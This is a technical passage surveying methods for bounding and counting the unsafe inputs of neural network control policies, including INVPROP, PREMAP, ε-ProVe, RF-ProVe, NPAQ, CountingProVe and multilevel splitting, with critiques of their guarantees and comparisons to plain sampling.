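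Better methods of building the diagrams cannot remove this risk. If units may ignore some of their inputs, one unit can test whether a clause has at least one true literal, and another can test whether all m clauses are true. Two layers can therefore encode any 3-SAT formula, and a small diagram of the network would immediately give the number of satisfying assignments. Unless P equals NP, no program can build small diagrams for all such networks in polynomial time. When a network's diagram grows too large, the tool NPAQ can estimate the count instead.

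Recurrent policies fit this approach only if their hidden state also consists of bits. Rounding each entry of an ordinary 64-entry hidden state to 8 bits would give 512 input bits, and the policy's arithmetic would no longer reduce to counting ones. A designer who wants exact answers about a policy's memory would have to choose a small binary memory before training.

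## Approximate preimages: proved bounds and probabilistic ones

Most trained policies are too large for their unsafe regions to be listed exactly, but an approximate list can still come with a guarantee. An inner bound is a set that provably lies inside the unsafe set, so every input in it is unsafe. An outer bound provably contains the whole unsafe set, so every input outside it is safe. The empty set is always a correct inner bound and the full domain a correct outer bound, so a useful method must also get close to the true set in reasonable time. Some newer methods give up the proof and return regions in which, with high probability, nearly every point is unsafe.

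### Straight lines around a ReLU

The proved bounds come from linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. Suppose a verifier knows that a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0, it is always off, so in both cases it is already linear. Otherwise,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the kink at zero with slope α.

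The verifier works back from the output to the inputs, replacing each ReLU with one of its bounding lines. This gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the network's output from below and above. Wherever the lower function is above the safety limit, the output must be too, so those inputs form an inner bound. The inputs where the upper function is above the limit form an outer bound. Each bound is what remains of the domain after one flat cut, or several if an unsafe output must meet several conditions, such as "forward" scoring higher than both "left" and "right".

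Take the toy network again, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) on the unit square, with outputs above 1/2 unsafe. Both weighted sums range from −1 to 1, so the upper line for each unit is (z + 1)/2. The two lines add up to

(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

This proves that f never exceeds 1, which excludes no points, so the outer bound is the whole square. The lower lines give a more useful bound. With α = 1 for the first unit and α = 0 for the second, f ≥ x1 − x2, so the triangle where x1 − x2 > 1/2 is unsafe. This triangle is half of the unsafe set, and the opposite choice gives the other half. No single choice of α values gives both triangles, because the lower function always has the form c(x1 − x2), which can exceed 1/2 on only one side of the diagonal.

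### Splitting the domain

Splitting the square along the diagonal makes both bounds exact. Where x1 > x2, the first unit is on and the second is off, so f = x1 − x2 and no relaxation is needed. On the other side, f = x2 − x1. This is a single split on the state of a ReLU, as in branch and bound.

Cutting the range of an input also works, but more slowly. A cut at x1 = 1/2 puts one triangle in each half. The verifier can then choose the slopes separately for each half, which makes the inner bound exact. The outer bound doesn't improve, because the upper function in the left half is 2/3 − (x1 − x2)/3, which is above 1/2 everywhere except at one corner, and the right half is its mirror image. A second cut at x2 = 1/2 makes the outer bound exact by producing four small squares. In the two squares on the diagonal, the upper function is exactly 1/2, so neither contains an unsafe point. In the other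 two, no unit changes state.

The halving algorithm for exact counts never finishes on this example, but four pieces are enough if the cuts are slanted. Cutting each of d inputs once already gives 2^d pieces, so splitting on inputs suits policies with few inputs. Splitting on ReLUs depends less on the number of inputs.

### INVPROP and the outer bound

Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, present INVPROP, a method for computing outer bounds on preimages. For a chosen direction c, it tries to minimise c·x over all inputs x with an unsafe output. If the minimum is b, every unsafe input satisfies c·x ≥ b. A proved lower bound on b also gives a valid constraint, though a looser one. INVPROP repeats this for several directions and keeps the inputs that satisfy every constraint.

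Relaxation needs a range for each hidden unit, and verifiers usually compute these ranges forwards from the inputs. Here the inputs can lie anywhere in the domain, so the ranges are wide and the lines are loose. INVPROP narrows the ranges by considering only inputs whose output is unsafe. It adds a term to the quantity being minimised, equal to γ times the amount by which the output falls short of being unsafe. When γ ≥ 0, this term is zero or negative for every unsafe input, so it cannot raise the minimum above its true value, and the bound is valid. INVPROP searches for the γ that gives the tightest bound. A narrower range in one layer can narrow the ranges in the layers before and after it, so INVPROP goes through the network several times.

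Without splitting, the outer bound is always convex. In the toy example, the smallest convex set that contains both triangles is a hexagon, the square without the corners around (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its area is 3/4, three times the unsafe area, and no choice of cuts can give a smaller outer bound.

Kotha and colleagues ran into the same limit with a classifier that is supposed to be confident only near its training data. They measured tightness as the area of the outer bound divided by the area of the true set, both estimated from a million random points, so a perfect bound scores 1. An exact solver with 40 cuts reached 1.47 in 26 minutes, while INVPROP reached 4.39 in under four seconds. After they divided the plane into four quadrants and bounded each separately, INVPROP reached 1.14 in 12 seconds, which is tighter than the exact solver's single convex set.

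Their main application is collision avoidance. The network in this case is the policy combined with the motion it causes, so the "unsafe inputs" are the states from which the agent hits an obstacle at the next step. Chaining several copies gives the states that lead to a collision several steps later. For a simple vehicle with a position and a velocity, followed back over ten steps, INVPROP's outer bound was 1.46 times the size of the true set and took 18 seconds. The best earlier tool took 43 seconds and was too large by a factor of about 4,000. On a drone with six state variables, INVPROP shrank the outer bound from a volume of 0.064 to 0.0000249 in a third of the time. (These two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570, although the text of the paper gives 257.)

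The same trick helps with the decision question. A verifier can assume that a violation exists, narrow the ranges accordingly, and conclude that the network is safe if no input is left. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to α,β-CROWN and tested it on 116 hard questions about an object detector with 167,000 neurons. The verifier settled 54 of them within five minutes, compared with 48 without INVPROP.

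### PREMAP and the inner bound

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) describes the first version of PREMAP, which focuses on inner bounds. The later version by Zhang and colleagues produces both inner and outer bounds. Both versions produce a list of polytopes that don't overlap.

PREMAP starts with one polytope for the whole domain. It then repeatedly picks the piece with the largest gap between the polytope and the true preimage, splits it, and computes a new polytope for each half. It estimates these gaps from random points. When splitting on inputs, it tries a cut along each one and keeps the one expected to yield the most volume. When splitting on ReLUs, it picks the unit that divides the random points most evenly between on and off.

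PREMAP also chooses the slopes α to make the polytope as large as possible, whereas an ordinary verifier chooses them to maximise the guaranteed minimum of the output. In the toy example, the minimum of c(x1 − x2) over the square is −|c|, so an ordinary verifier would choose c = 0. That gives the best possible guaranteed minimum, f ≥ 0, but an empty inner bound. PREMAP chooses c = 1 or c = −1.

Zhang and colleagues measure an inner bound by its coverage, the share of the true set's volume that it contains. Computing the true volume is #P-hard, so they estimate it by sampling. A result such as "90 per cent coverage" therefore comes with a proof that every listed polytope lies inside the set, but the 90 per cent is only as reliable as the sample. To prove that at least a given share of the domain is safe, say 90 per cent, PREMAP computes the exact volume of the listed polytopes once the estimate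 reaches that target. This proof does not require an estimate of the true set's volume.

On the nine vertical collision-avoidance networks, the first version covered 91 per cent of the "clear of conflict" set with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds. The exact list contains about eleven times as many polytopes.

On larger networks, PREMAP's coverage can drop abruptly as the input range grows. The aircraft controller for one task, Dubin's rejoin, has two layers of 256 ReLUs. When one of its inputs could vary between −0.2 and 0.2, PREMAP covered 75 per cent of the set with 61 polytopes in 78 seconds. When the range grew to −0.3 to 0.3, it produced 1,002 polytopes in 21 minutes and covered only 58 per cent. Coverage also fell for a classifier of handwritten digits, where PREMAP split on ReLUs and looked for the images that the network still classifies correctly after a small change to every pixel. It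 covered 75 per cent in five minutes for changes of up to 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 16.5 per cent in eight and a half minutes for changes of up to 0.09.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP, is at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on reinforcement-learning control tasks and can handle convolutional image networks, which PREMAP could not. The gains come from tighter bounds, a better choice of which ReLU to split, and drawing new random points only where needed. PREMAP2 also gives a confidence interval for the estimated volumes, which shows how uncertain a coverage figure is. It accepts input distributions other than the uniform one, so a developer who knows how often the policy visits each part of the domain can weight the parts accordingly.

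### ε-ProVe and the tolerance argument

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2024), replace the proof with a random test. Their method, ε-ProVe, draws n random points from a box and runs the network on each. If all n outputs are unsafe, it lists the box as unsafe, and if all are safe, as safe. If the outputs are mixed, it halves the box and tests both halves. It discards boxes that have shrunk to side ε, so they appear on neither list.

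The test rests on a result about tolerance limits that Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Pick a share R, say 99.5 per cent, and let t be the output level that exactly this share of the box reaches or exceeds. Now take the smallest of n random outputs. It can lie above t only if all n points fall in that part of the box, which happens with probability Rⁿ. Otherwise it is at most t, and then at least a share R of the box has outputs no smaller than the smallest one in the sample. The probability of this is

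n ∫_R^1 x^(n−1) dx = 1 − Rⁿ.

If the smallest of n sampled outputs is above the safety limit, every output at least as large is unsafe too. A box in which more than 0.5 per cent of the volume is safe will therefore pass as unsafe with a probability below 0.995ⁿ, which is less than 0.1 per cent for n = 1,379. The argument requires only that one can run the network, so it applies to any architecture, and n doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

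The chance that at least one box is wrong grows with the number of boxes. For all m boxes to be right with 99.9 per cent confidence, (1 − Rⁿ)^m must be at least 0.999. With 10,000 boxes, this requires 3,216 samples per box, little more than twice the number for a single box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

Their formula uses the number of boxes on the list, but it should use the number of boxes that the method tests. With 1,379 samples, an average of one in a thousand bad boxes could pass the test, and that one might be the only box on the list. To keep the chance that any bad box passes below 0.1 per cent, only 3,500 samples are needed for up to about 41,000 tests.

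Within that limit, up to 0.5 per cent of each listed box may have the wrong label, and the errors can be anywhere in the box. There is also a chance of up to 0.1 per cent that more than 0.5 per cent of some listed box is mislabelled. The test can easily miss small unsafe regions. If 0.01 per cent of a domain is unsafe, 3,500 random points miss the unsafe part about 70 per cent of the time, and ε-ProVe then lists the entire domain as safe after its first test.

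The paper also states a coverage guarantee, but it is of little practical use. It applies only if upright boxes can fill the set exactly, which rules out the toy's triangles and any other set with slanted edges. It also requires ε^d to be larger than 1 − R, where d is the number of inputs and each input runs from 0 to 1. With R at 99.5 per cent and five inputs, ε must be at least 0.347. The theorem then requires boxes at least 3ε wide, which is wider than the domain.

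Coverage was nevertheless high in the experiments. For two small networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe finished in under half a second, while exact counting took more than three hours. It listed 78.5 per cent of one domain as safe, against a true share of 79.1 per cent, and 43.7 per cent of the other, against 44.5 per cent. For one ACAS Xu network, it returned 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They covered 97.47 per cent of the domain, while the safe share estimated from a million sampled points was 99.25 per cent.

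### RF-ProVe and overlapping boxes

ε-ProVe always cuts a box in the middle, so it can need hundreds of small boxes to follow one edge. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, let the data determine the cuts. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and trains a collection of decision trees to tell the unsafe ones from the safe ones. Each tree compares one input at a time with a threshold, at most five times in a row, so each of its leaves is an upright box. Leaves that contain only unsafe points become candidates.

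Such a leaf may look pure just because few points fell into it. RF-ProVe therefore draws 1,379 fresh points from the box and discards the box if any of them is safe. It goes through the trees until the list reaches the target coverage, which it estimates by sampling. On a moon-landing task, checking the boxes with fresh points reduced the share of the listed volume that was wrong from 3.5 to 0.3 per cent, and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

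Marzari and colleagues aim to guarantee, with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, that at most 0.5 per cent of the whole list's volume is wrong. Their procedure gives a weaker guarantee because it allows a failure probability of 0.1 per cent for each box, and these probabilities add up. For a list of 136 boxes, the length it reached on Dubin's rejoin, the chance that at least one box has more than 0.5 per cent of its volume wrong could be as high as 13 per cent, and higher still once the rejected candidates are counted as tests. For 1,024 boxes, using about 2,760 fresh points per box instead of 1,379 would bring the total failure probability back to 0.1 per cent.

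The boxes may also overlap, in which case the list can have a larger error than any single box on it. Suppose two boxes share nearly all of their volume, and each has its own strip of safe points that makes up 0.5 per cent of its volume. The combined region includes both strips but only one copy of the shared part, so almost 1 per cent of it is safe. The paper's proof adds the volumes of the boxes as if they were disjoint.

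A third weakness is that RF-ProVe accepts a leaf without drawing fresh points if it already contains 1,379 training points. The tree's cuts were chosen to keep safe training points out of such leaves, so the points inside are not an independent sample and the tolerance argument doesn't strictly apply to them. The errors that Marzari and colleagues measured were all below 0.5 per cent, so these weaknesses may matter little on their tasks, but they make the evidence for the list as a whole partly experimental.

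### How the methods compare

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the exact method with three approximate ones, using results from the RF-ProVe paper. The table adds the number of pieces, also taken from that paper. The target coverage was 90 per cent for the vertical collision-avoidance system (VCAS) and Dubin's rejoin, and 75 per cent for the other two tasks.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
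|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 s |
| Cartpole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.47% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| Cartpole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 s |
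| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.51% | 0.5% | 12.2 s |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.63% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe is about 40 times as fast as PREMAP on VCAS and ten times as fast on Dubin's rejoin, where it was the only method to reach the target. On the lunar lander its lead is small, 59 seconds against 85, and PREMAP's result is free of errors. PREMAP's coverage can grow for as long as it runs, so it could exceed the 78.7 per cent reported on Dubin's rejoin. It returned 1,002 polytopes both here and in the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that it stopped at a preset number of splits. The comparison omits PREMAP2, which would take about one minute on this task instead of PREMAP's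 eleven if its tenfold speed-up holds.

The survey describes the figures as coverage of the unsafe set, but the VCAS rows are for the states in which the network advises "clear of conflict", which are not unsafe in themselves. This doesn't affect the speed comparison, since the same algorithms work for any set of outputs.

The numbers of pieces are harder to compare because the methods return different shapes. The exact method and PREMAP return polytopes with slanted sides, although the RF-ProVe paper says that all four methods return upright boxes. Shape matters more as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network with 20 inputs between 0 and 1 is unsafe when their average exceeds 1/2. One slanted cut describes this set exactly. The largest upright box inside it has side 1/2 and fills about a millionth of the domain, so covering 90 per cent of the set with such boxes would take at least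 470,000 of them. If 0.5 per cent of a box may lie outside the unsafe set, its side can grow to about 0.75, which makes its volume more than 3,000 times as large. Much of the advantage of the probabilistic methods may therefore come from this small tolerance, and not only from replacing proofs with samples.

None of these experiments involves a recurrent policy. Both approaches can in principle extend to one, because straight lines can also enclose the S-shaped functions in a gated unit, and the sampling test doesn't depend on the network's internals. But a hidden state can easily have more than 30 entries, the largest number of inputs on which Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe. That test used synthetic data and permitted an error of 5 per cent.

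### Shields and debugging

A developer who wants to find out why a policy fails needs an inner bound, because every input in it is a real failure. An error of 0.3 per cent does little harm here, since the developer can run the network on any suspicious point before investigating it. Missing regions matter more, because retraining on the failures found may leave the others in place.

A shield needs an outer bound on the unsafe set, because it lets the policy act on any unsafe input that its list of regions misses. Running the network on the current input is not enough when sensor readings are noisy, since an input close to the reading might be unsafe, or when the shield has to intervene several steps before a collision. In these cases it needs regions. An inner bound on the safe set serves the same purpose, because everything outside it forms an outer bound on the unsafe set. PREMAP can therefore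 supply a shield with either bound.

If a shield used an inner bound on the unsafe set instead, the uncovered volume would be its main weakness. RF-ProVe's list for Dubin's rejoin leaves out 9.9 per cent of the target set, and 0.3 per cent of the list lies outside that set. If the target set were the unsafe one, the wrongly included points would cause a few unnecessary interventions, while the missing tenth could lead to accidents. Coverage also measures volume rather than how often the agent visits a region, so a policy might spend most of its time in the uncovered tenth or never enter it.

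A shield that trusts only the inputs covered by safe boxes will intervene unnecessarily on safe inputs outside them. The ACAS Xu list from ε-ProVe covers 97.47 per cent of the domain with safe boxes. If inputs were uniform, the shield would intervene on the other 2.53 per cent, although only about 0.75 per cent are unsafe. The uncovered region also isn't a proved outer bound on the unsafe set, because up to 0.5 per cent of each "safe" box may be unsafe. That amounts to as much as 0.49 per cent of the domain, which is nearly two thirds of all unsafe inputs because the unsafe set is so small. The real figure is probably much lower, but the guarantee doesn't exclude this one.

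Control barrier functions extend the idea of a shield over time. A barrier function assigns each state a number, which is zero or more in the states the designer considers safe, and the controller permits only actions that keep it at or above zero. If such an action exists in every safe state, the system never leaves the safe set. The designer has to exclude both collisions and states that lead to one later. An outer bound like INVPROP's, traced back over several steps, helps to find those earlier states. In practice the barrier function is often another trained network. As Marzari and colleagues point out, somebody then has to verify that network too, over the whole relevant state space.

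## Estimating how many inputs are unsafe: NPAQ, CountingProVe and plain sampling

A developer who only wants to know how large the unsafe set is doesn't need a list of regions and may not need an exact count. How hard the size is to estimate depends mostly on how one measures the error.

### Relative and absolute error

An estimate with a guaranteed relative error of 10 per cent is within 10 per cent of the true value, so it puts a count of 1,000 between 900 and 1,100. Such an estimate is zero exactly when the count is zero, so it also answers the NP-hard question of whether the count is zero, as in the hardness result of Barceló and colleagues. The same is true of an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Estimating volume is no easier. In the earlier network with steep ramps, a formula with one satisfying assignment gives an unsafe volume of about 2⁻ⁿ. If the ramps are narrow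 enough, an unsatisfiable formula gives a volume thousands of times smaller, so even a crude relative estimate is enough to tell the two apart.

An absolute error is a fixed amount, such as one percentage point of the domain. Here random sampling is enough. Draw n inputs independently and uniformly from the domain, run the network on each, and let p̂ be the share that turn out unsafe. If p is the true violation rate, Hoeffding's inequality states that

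Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

For 99 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln(200)/(2e²), or about 2.65/e². Estimating the rate to within one percentage point therefore takes about 26,500 samples. For the toy policy with output |h1 − h2|, that many random states would almost certainly give a violation rate between 24 and 26 per cent.

The inequality doesn't depend on the number of inputs or ReLUs. Each sample is like a coin toss that lands on "unsafe" with probability p, and the network's complexity affects only how long each sample takes. A network that encodes a logic formula with thousands of variables needs the same 26,500 samples as the toy example. This is consistent with the hardness of exact counting, because the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the allowed error. Recovering an exact count for 64 binary inputs requires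 an error of about 10⁻²⁰, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ samples.

Sampling needs many more points when violations are rare. If 0.15 per cent of a domain is unsafe, an estimate accurate to one percentage point cannot rule out a rate of zero. To estimate the true rate p to within 10 per cent of its value with 95 per cent confidence, the sample must contain about 400 unsafe points, which takes about 400/p points in all. That is 400,000 points if one input in a thousand is unsafe, and 400 billion if one in a billion is.

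### NPAQ: approximate counting with a solver

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications*, wanted a relative guarantee that holds however rare the violations are, and accepted that their tool would have to solve NP-hard problems to provide it. The tool, NPAQ, works on binarised networks. (Baluta and colleagues also proved that exact counting is #P-hard for these networks, four years before the theorem of Marzari and colleagues on networks in general.)

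NPAQ first translates the network into a logic formula, in which each unit becomes a condition on how many of its inputs are 1. In one example, a unit adds three inputs of −1 or +1 and switches on if the sum is at least −0.87. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the unit is on when at least two inputs are +1. A small sorting circuit turns this condition into clauses. It moves all the ones to the front, so the condition holds if the second bit in the sorted list is 1.

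Such circuits need extra variables, which can distort the count. The condition "x1 and x3 are both 1" has one solution, but its encoding in the paper has two, because one of the extra variables can be either 0 or 1. NPAQ therefore counts only the different settings of the original inputs. Baluta and colleagues prove that their encoding preserves this number for every unit, and also when NPAQ joins the encodings of all the units and the property.

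The next step uses ApproxMC3, an existing approximate counter for logic formulas. It adds random conditions to the formula, typically parity conditions such as "an odd number of x1, x4 and x7 are 1". Each condition keeps about half of the remaining solutions, and the counter adds conditions until few enough solutions are left for a satisfiability solver to list. If ten conditions leave 37 solutions, the estimate is 37 × 2¹⁰ = 37,888. The counter repeats this with new conditions and takes the median estimate, which makes a large error unlikely.

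The result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses ε and δ. This holds even when solutions are rare, because the solver searches for them instead of relying on random sampling.

The number of solver calls grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. An instant solver would therefore make approximate counting easy, though an instant decision verifier is not believed to make exact counting easy. In practice each call can take exponential time, so NPAQ does not contradict the result that relative estimates are hard to compute.

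### How NPAQ performed

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 networks with one to three internal layers and between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters. They turned questions about these networks into 1,056 formulas and gave each formula 24 hours on one processor core. NPAQ solved 1,025 of them, or 97.1 per cent. Of the 31 it didn't solve, 27 came from the largest architecture, with layers of 200, 100 and 100 units.

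The NPAQ experiments used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate can therefore be anywhere from 556 to 1,800, and up to one estimate in five may fall outside that range. The actual errors were probably much smaller. On three fairness formulas, tightening ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the estimates by at most about 10 per cent, but made the counter take 16 times as long on average.

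Many of these questions did not need a solver. In the robustness tests, NPAQ counted how many ways of flipping up to five pixels in a 10-by-10 black-and-white image change the network's answer. Each question covers at most 75 million images, and a program could run a network this small on all of them in minutes, although Baluta and colleagues describe the space as too large to check one by one. These questions accounted for 26 of the 31 timeouts, including one with only 161,700 images.

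The other tests had up to 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, too many to check, but most of the shares NPAQ reported there were large. The smallest above zero was 0.15 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 random inputs would give the same guarantee as NPAQ, an estimate within a factor of 1.8 with 80 per cent confidence. Baluta and colleagues reject random sampling because, as they correctly note, it needs far too many samples when counts are very low. If one input in 2⁶⁶ were unsafe, only a method like theirs would have a chance of detecting it, but few of their reported results are of this kind. One fairness result was 0.00 per cent, and there a sample could only have given an upper limit.

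Their experiment on trojan attacks also shows how much a violation rate depends on which inputs are counted. In a trojan attack, an attacker trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever the image contains a certain pattern. For one network, the attack succeeded on 68 per cent of test images with the pattern, but on only 5.8 per cent of all possible images with it. Almost all possible images look like random noise, so the second figure is a poor measure of how the network treats photographs or handwriting.

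NPAQ does not apply to ordinary ReLU policies. Rounding a trained network's weights to two values produces a different network, and Marzari and colleagues note that its unsafe inputs generally differ from the original's.

### CountingProVe: random halving

The paper by Marzari and colleagues that proves the counting theorem also presents CountingProVe, an approximate method for ordinary networks. Like NPAQ, it uses an idea from counting the solutions of logic formulas. It repeatedly halves the unsafe set until the rest is small enough to count, but it does this by cutting the domain, whereas NPAQ adds parity conditions.

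Each run starts with the whole domain as a box. The method draws random points from the box, keeps the unsafe ones, and finds their median along one input. It cuts the box there, so that each side contains about half of the unsafe points, and keeps one side chosen by a fair coin toss. It repeats these steps until, after s cuts, the remaining box (the leaf) is small enough for an exact counter. The method then computes the share of the original domain that is both unsafe and in the leaf, and multiplies it by 2^(s − β). The factor 2^s compensates for the halvings, and the small number β lowers the estimate slightly as a safety margin. After t runs, the method takes the lowest estimate as a lower bound on the violation rate.

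In the toy square, a quarter of the domain is unsafe. A cut at x1 = 1/2 leaves an eighth of the domain unsafe on each side, and doubling either side gives exactly 1/4. A worse cut at x1 = 1/4 leaves 3/32 on the left and 5/32 on the right, so doubling gives an estimate of either 3/16 or 5/16. The average of these two estimates is still 1/4.

The proof that the bound is valid uses this average. Each coin toss keeps an unsafe point with probability 1/2, wherever the cuts fall, so the point reaches the leaf with probability 2⁻ˢ. The expected unsafe volume in the leaf is therefore 2⁻ˢ times the total, and the expected estimate is 2^(−β) times the true rate R. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Setting c = 2^β shows that a single run overestimates R with probability at most 2^(−β). The lowest of t independent estimates exceeds R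 only if all of them do, which has probability at most 2^(−βt).

Marzari and colleagues set β = 0.02 and t = 350. The proof guarantees only that a single run overestimates the rate at most 98.6 per cent of the time, but the lower bound fails with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8 per cent. Applying the same procedure to the safe points gives a lower bound on the safe share, and subtracting this from 1 gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

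The resulting interval is wrong if either bound is wrong, and the chance of this can be as high as 2 × 2⁻⁷, or 1.6 per cent. The proved confidence is therefore 98.4 per cent, slightly below the 99 per cent stated. The paper claims that the interval is correct with the same probability as each bound, which would be 99.2 per cent. Using 383 runs for each bound instead of 350 would raise the proved confidence to 99 per cent.

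β also limits how narrow the interval can be. Even with perfectly balanced cuts, the lower bound is 2^(−β)R and the upper bound is 1 − 2^(−β)(1 − R), so the width is 1 − 2^(−β) for any true rate R. For β = 0.02 that is 1.4 percentage points. A larger β needs fewer runs but gives a much wider interval. On a network whose true rate is 55.22 per cent, five runs with β = 1.5 took 32 seconds and gave an interval of 19.39 to 84.35 per cent. With β = 0.02, 350 runs took 34 minutes and gave 54.13 to 57.5 per cent.

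### Results on the aircraft networks

On ACAS Xu, where the exact counter ran out of time, CountingProVe took about four hours per network and returned intervals with an average width of 2.83 percentage points. For network 2_7, the interval was 2.35 to 5.22 per cent after 240 minutes.

Marzari and colleagues also tested five networks on property 3, which holds on all of them, so the true violation rate is zero. The lower bounds were correctly zero, but the upper bounds ranged from 2.26 to 2.88 per cent. The safety margin accounts for 1.4 points of this, and most of the rest probably comes from small errors in the medians. With 3 million random points per cut, the median of a completely safe box typically misses the middle by 0.03 per cent of the box's width. Over 45 cuts, these errors change the estimate by about 0.4 per cent, and the lowest of 350 runs will be roughly 1.1 per cent too low.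 Together, the safety margin and the median errors would give an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent, close to the average of the five reported values. More samples per cut would reduce the median errors but not the safety margin.

### What plain sampling would have given

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,200 uniform samples give an interval of width 2.83 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. An ordinary computer can run an ACAS Xu network on that many inputs in well under a second. CountingProVe draws more than 200 times as many points to place a single cut. If every cut uses the full 3 million points, computing both bounds for one network takes over 90 billion.

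Hoeffding's inequality is also a cautious choice here, because it allows for rates near 50 per cent, where samples vary most. For low rates, an exact binomial interval, computed from the number of unsafe points in the sample, is much narrower. The table compares the two approaches on three networks for which ProVe_SLR, the faster exact counter, later found the violation rate. The last column gives the 99 per cent binomial interval for a sample of 13,200 points whose unsafe share is as close as possible to that rate.

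| Network | Exact rate | CountingProVe | 13,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4_3 | 1.43% | 1.30% to 3.61% | 1.18% to 1.72% |
| ACAS Xu 4_9 | 0.15% | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.08% to 0.26% |
| ACAS Xu 5_8 | 2.2% | 1.96% to 4.65% | 1.88% to 2.55% |

All three of CountingProVe's intervals contain the exact rate, but sampling estimates it more precisely. With 3 million samples, the number used for one cut, even Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval 0.19 percentage points wide. Marzari and colleagues wanted to rank the networks but could not because their intervals overlapped. The sampling interval might be narrow enough to rank many of them.

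The CountingProVe paper doesn't compare the method with plain sampling. It recommends CountingProVe because it is much faster than exact counting, works with any verifier, and gives bounds that hold however badly the cuts divide the unsafe points. These claims are fair, but Hoeffding's inequality also holds for every network and needs no cuts or verifier.

Counting exactly in the leaf has little advantage over sampling because the leaf is tiny. For a network with five inputs between 0 and 1 and a grid step of 0.001, 45 halvings reduce 10¹⁵ grid points to about 28, few enough to run the network on all of them without a verifier.

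A better argument for CountingProVe is that its lower bound can have a small relative error. When the cuts are well balanced, the bound is only a few per cent below the true rate, even if that rate is tiny. Plain sampling gives no positive lower bound when the sample contains no unsafe points. But CountingProVe also uses random sampling to find the unsafe points it needs to balance its cuts. When it finds none, it cuts at random, nearly every leaf misses the unsafe set, and the lowest of the 350 estimates is zero.

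This may be what happened on network 3_2, where the interval was 0 to 2.50 per cent. On network 3_3, it was 0 to 2.54 per cent. Marzari and colleagues list 3_3 among the 34 networks that violate property 2, but they also report that a decision verifier proved the property for it in 74 seconds. The interval is correct either way, so it does not show which result is right. To measure rare violations, the method would need a better way to find unsafe points.

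### When a sample contains no violation

If the true violation rate is p, then n random inputs will all be safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. So 3,000 safe samples show with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1 per cent. ε-ProVe uses the same calculation to label a box as safe. On property 3, 13,200 safe samples would show with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.035 per cent, whereas CountingProVe's bounds are above 2 per cent.

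The upper bound that plain sampling gives on the rate of unsafe inputs never reaches zero. A decision verifier that proves the property shows that the rate is zero, so it makes sense to try one first on networks small enough for it. For larger networks, bounding the rate at one in a billion requires 3 billion samples, all of them safe. Running that many is feasible on a small network but can take too much computation on a large one, even though a policy that makes billions of decisions may need a bound that low.

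### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used it to estimate the share of inputs that violate a property. The method needs a score that measures how close each input comes to a violation, such as the gap between the output and the safety limit.

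Suppose the toy policy is unsafe only when |h1 − h2| exceeds 0.999, which is true of one state in a million. The method starts with, for example, 10,000 random states and keeps the tenth with the largest |h1 − h2|, all above about 0.684. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy by a random walk that keeps |h1 − h2| above 0.684. The top tenth of the new states lie above about 0.9, and the next steps raise this threshold to about 0.968, 0.99, 0.997 and finally 0.999. Each of the six steps keeps a tenth of the states, so the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

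Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties whose answers were already known. The method found a violation for each of the 172 properties that fail and none for the 328 that hold. Plain sampling with 10 billion points per property missed eight of the rarest violations. For the more common violations, the two methods' estimated rates matched. A typical run took about three seconds with multilevel splitting and three minutes with plain sampling.

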